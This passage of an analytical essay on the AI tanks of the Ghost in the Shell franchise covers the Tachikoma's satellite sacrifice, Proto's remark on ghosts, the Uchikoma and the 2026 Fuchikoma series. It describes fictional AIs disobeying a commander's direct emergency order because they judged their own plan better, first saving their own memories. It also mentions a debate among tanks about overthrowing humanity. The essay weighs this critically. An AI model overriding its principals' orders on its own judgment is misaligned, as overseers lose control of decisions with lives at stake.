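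The new rule protects the Tachikoma's personalities from one another, but people can still edit the tanks' minds. In the episode "Afternoon of the Machines", Section 9 recaptures Dr. Asuda, a government scientist who tried to defect because the state won't let him hold patents on his inventions. He developed the neurochip in the Tachikoma's AI by himself, and one of the tanks asks whether he is its father. When technicians rebuilt the tanks, he had put a trace of himself into their memory as a record of his achievement, but he now decides to delete it in case it makes their AI unstable again.

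The Tachikomas' AIs run on servers in an artificial satellite. They also dive into computer networks for Section 9, each appearing as an avatar, and can't occupy their tanks while they do. A Tachikoma's AI could presumably survive the loss of its tank, but losing the satellite would threaten all of the AIs at once.

### The satellite and the missile

The season ends in Dejima, a district where refugees have risen up under a leader named Kuze. Women Write About Comics (2015) describes him as Kusanagi's first love and the season's main antagonist. He wants people to give up their bodies and live on the network as ghosts, which he considers a higher form of existence.

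A nuclear missile is heading for the district. Kuze, trapped underground with Kusanagi, decides to move the refugees' ghosts to the network before the missile hits. Kusanagi orders the Tachikoma to secure space there for three million people. Meanwhile, Batou is trying to break through to Kusanagi and Kuze with a huge cross-shaped piece of masonry.

The Tachikoma don't carry out the order. They store their own memories on the network instead, then crash their satellite into the missile. This prevents a nuclear explosion, and the refugees survive in their own bodies.

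The three Tachikoma that came back for Batou had left their civilian jobs without orders. This time the tanks disobey a direct order that Kusanagi gave in an emergency. They still serve its purpose, which is to save the refugees, and their plan would save more if it worked. Even a perfect transfer would have left three million people without bodies, and nobody could guarantee that the transfer would succeed.

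But the crash was also a gamble. If the satellite had missed, the refugees would have lost their bodies and had no place on the network, because the Tachikoma had not made room for them. Kusanagi's order made more sense if the satellite was unlikely to hit, or if she thought a ghost on the network was as good as a living person. A supervisor could be grateful for what the Tachikoma did and still be alarmed that they had overridden their commander's order, with three million lives at stake, because they thought they knew a better way.

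The Tachikoma's agreement in *2nd GIG* is more impressive than the Fuchikoma's unanimous refusal to rebel, because the Tachikoma have had a season to develop separately and still act together. They are the same model and share a good deal of data, so they aren't fully independent judges, but at least one of them could more easily have said no than a Fuchikoma could.

It is less clear what they gave up. Tazaki calls the crash an act of self-sacrifice and compares it to the end of *Blade Runner* (1982), in which an artificial human spares the man who has been hunting his kind. But the Tachikoma had saved their memories first, and they return in a later film. They may have seen the backup as survival, or only as a record to leave behind. Either way, they lost the satellite that housed them and had no assurance that anyone would restore them.

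### Tazaki's defence of the body

Tazaki reads the crash as a defence of embodied life. Kuze offers a choice between having a body and joining the network, and Kusanagi finds the network appealing. She seems to believe his claim that even a failed attempt would make them pioneers of a new stage in human development. In Tazaki's view, the Tachikoma reject the choice. They are always connected, yet they have spent the series finding out what they can do with arms, sensors and paper books. They save the refugees as physical beings who can go on making such discoveries.

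This reading fits Kamiyama's plot well. The human characters are ready to abandon the body, while the machines that could most easily do without one preserve it for everyone else. The reading also continues Tazaki's argument that slow, physical learning made the bookworm an individual.

Tazaki's claim is less convincing as an account of what the Tachikoma were thinking. They might have judged that stopping a missile was a better way to save people than copying them, which requires no view about bodies. They also moved their own memories to the network, so they accepted for themselves something like what they refused to arrange for the refugees. They may have thought it suited them and not humans, but that would be a narrower claim than Tazaki's.

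### Proto's statement about ghosts

After the first season's attack, Kusanagi's only regret was that she had never entered the Tachikoma's AI to find out whether what they had acquired was a ghost. In *2nd GIG*, Proto, an android with his own AI, sees the satellite sacrifice and tells the viewers that the Tachikoma do have ghosts.

Proto infers from the Tachikomas' behaviour that they have a ghost, without testing them, and as an AI he might have his own reasons for wanting other AIs to have one. His word alone proves little. But he speaks at the climax of the season, where a writer might well put a conclusion he wants viewers to accept, so the line is better evidence of how Kamiyama's series is meant to be understood than of anything Section 9 could have verified.

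*2nd GIG* reuses much of Shirow's "Phantom Fund", including the death of the rookie Yano. With Eyes East notes that in this version Saito, Section 9's sniper, says a ghost can never be retrieved. His remark complicates the matter because technicians have by then restored the Tachikoma from backups. If he is right about every kind of ghost, the restored tanks either had none to lose or had to develop new ones, but he may have meant only humans. Kuze's plan depends on a ghost being able to leave its body and survive, so the characters don't agree on how ghosts work.

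The sacrifice shows that the Tachikoma could put other people's lives ahead of an order and probably their own safety. The stories define a ghost only loosely, so it is unclear whether doing this requires one.

### The Uchikoma

Kamiyama's film *Solid State Society* takes place in 2034, two years after Kusanagi left Section 9, according to Apple TV's *GHOST IN THE SHELL STAND ALONE COMPLEX Solid State Society*. Togusa now leads a larger team. Its tanks are a replacement model called the Uchikoma, which Section 9 uses much as it used the Tachikoma before they had learned anything. Togusa once called the Tachikoma just machines, but that description fits the Uchikoma better.

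The engineers had tried to reproduce the Tachikomas' self-awareness and failed. Their failure suggests that nobody had designed it into them and that a similar AI in a similar tank was not enough, but it doesn't show what else was needed. Engineers could copy the natural oil fairly easily, but would have more trouble reproducing Batou's fondness for a particular machine.

The Tachikoma return when Kusanagi does, first as avatars on the network with different decals and their own names: Max, Musashi, Loki and Conan. Kamiyama took the names from Kusanagi's AI partners in *Man-Machine Interface*, Shirow's sequel to the manga. The Tachikoma later receive bodies again and rejoin Section 9 as full members. With names, they could settle which of them met Miki, for example, without waiting for Batou to call one of them.

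*Ghost in the Shell: Arise* (2013–2015) has its own talking tank, the Logicoma, but it doesn't develop the idea of merged machines becoming different from one another. *SAC_2045* (2020–2022), which Kamiyama directed with Shinji Aramaki, brings back the Tachikoma but doesn't change that idea much either.

### The Fuchikoma return in 2026

The studio Science SARU restored the Fuchikoma in *The Ghost in the Shell*, a ten-episode series that ran from 7 July to 8 September 2026. Toh EnJoe wrote the scripts, and Tōma Kimura, who works under the name Mokochan, directed. Egan (2026) observes in *The Ghost in the Shell is still haunted by the past* that much of the early discussion concerned how faithful the series is to Shirow's manga.

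Mokochan set out to keep even the small details. In a Japanese interview, *原作ベース”と話題の『攻殻機動隊』新アニメ* (気賀沢, 2026), he compared the manga to a tree with one thick trunk and unusually rich branches. He thought the whole structure depended on the branches, including the notes in the margins, and that if any were cut, the result would no longer be an adaptation of the manga. The series therefore puts Shirow's notes on screen. The Fuchikoma benefit from this approach because much of what they do is incidental to the plot. For example, their request for natural oil could be cut without affecting the plot about stolen gold.

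The 2026 series keeps the rebellion debate, in its third episode, but seems to change the ending. In the manga the Fuchikoma decide that revolution is a stupid idea, whereas in the series they reach no conclusion. Kusanagi then keeps a close eye on them, which makes more sense with this ending because they might still decide to overthrow humanity.

Reviewers disagree about whether she still stages the debate. It seems unlikely that a series this careful about details would drop the trick, but a viewer could easily miss it if the explanation appears briefly in an on-screen note.

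There is even less evidence about the nightly merge. In Asian Spaces comes closest when it mentions the tanks' "collective programming", which suggests that Kusanagi can reach all of them at once but not that Section 9 pools their memories. The series may well keep synchronization in the background or in a note, but it has no story like Kamiyama's, in which the tanks can't work out whose memory is whose.

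The casting also makes the machines less distinct. Tomoko Kaneda voices the Fuchikoma in Japanese and Lizzie Freeman voices them in English, while the English version of *Stand Alone Complex* used several actresses for the Tachikoma.

Kusanagi is suspicious of the Fuchikoma, but she does some of the worst damage with one herself. With Eyes East notes that during a pursuit in "Junk Jungle", she opens fire with its miniguns and a civilian dies. The AI had not rebelled or malfunctioned, so monitoring the tanks for dangerous ideas would not have stopped her.

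In the last episode, the Puppet Master tells Kusanagi that, as a program that cannot die, it is unable to evolve and will stagnate. It wants to merge with her and become a living being that can reproduce and die. Section 9 produces nothing new when it merges the Fuchikoma with machines almost identical to themselves, but the Puppet Master expects something new from merging with somebody unlike itself.

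Mokochan thinks real AI has made all this easier to follow. At a press event that Wescott (2026) published as *Roundtable Interview*, he said that many of the manga's first readers probably didn't understand the power of AI, whereas people have now dealt with it themselves. But his example was more about wireless networks than minds. He recalled that early readers didn't know about Wi-Fi, so they wondered whether characters who communicated by brainwaves were using telepathy. That matches Shirow's own explanation for drawing cables.

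In Asian Spaces' reaction to the rebellion scene supports him better. The reviewer found it "wild" to watch Kusanagi guard against an AI takeover in the age of ChatGPT and OpenAI. In 1989 the same scene could pass as a joke about tanks who didn't want to clean themselves. Science SARU is working on another *Ghost in the Shell* anime, announced in October 2026.
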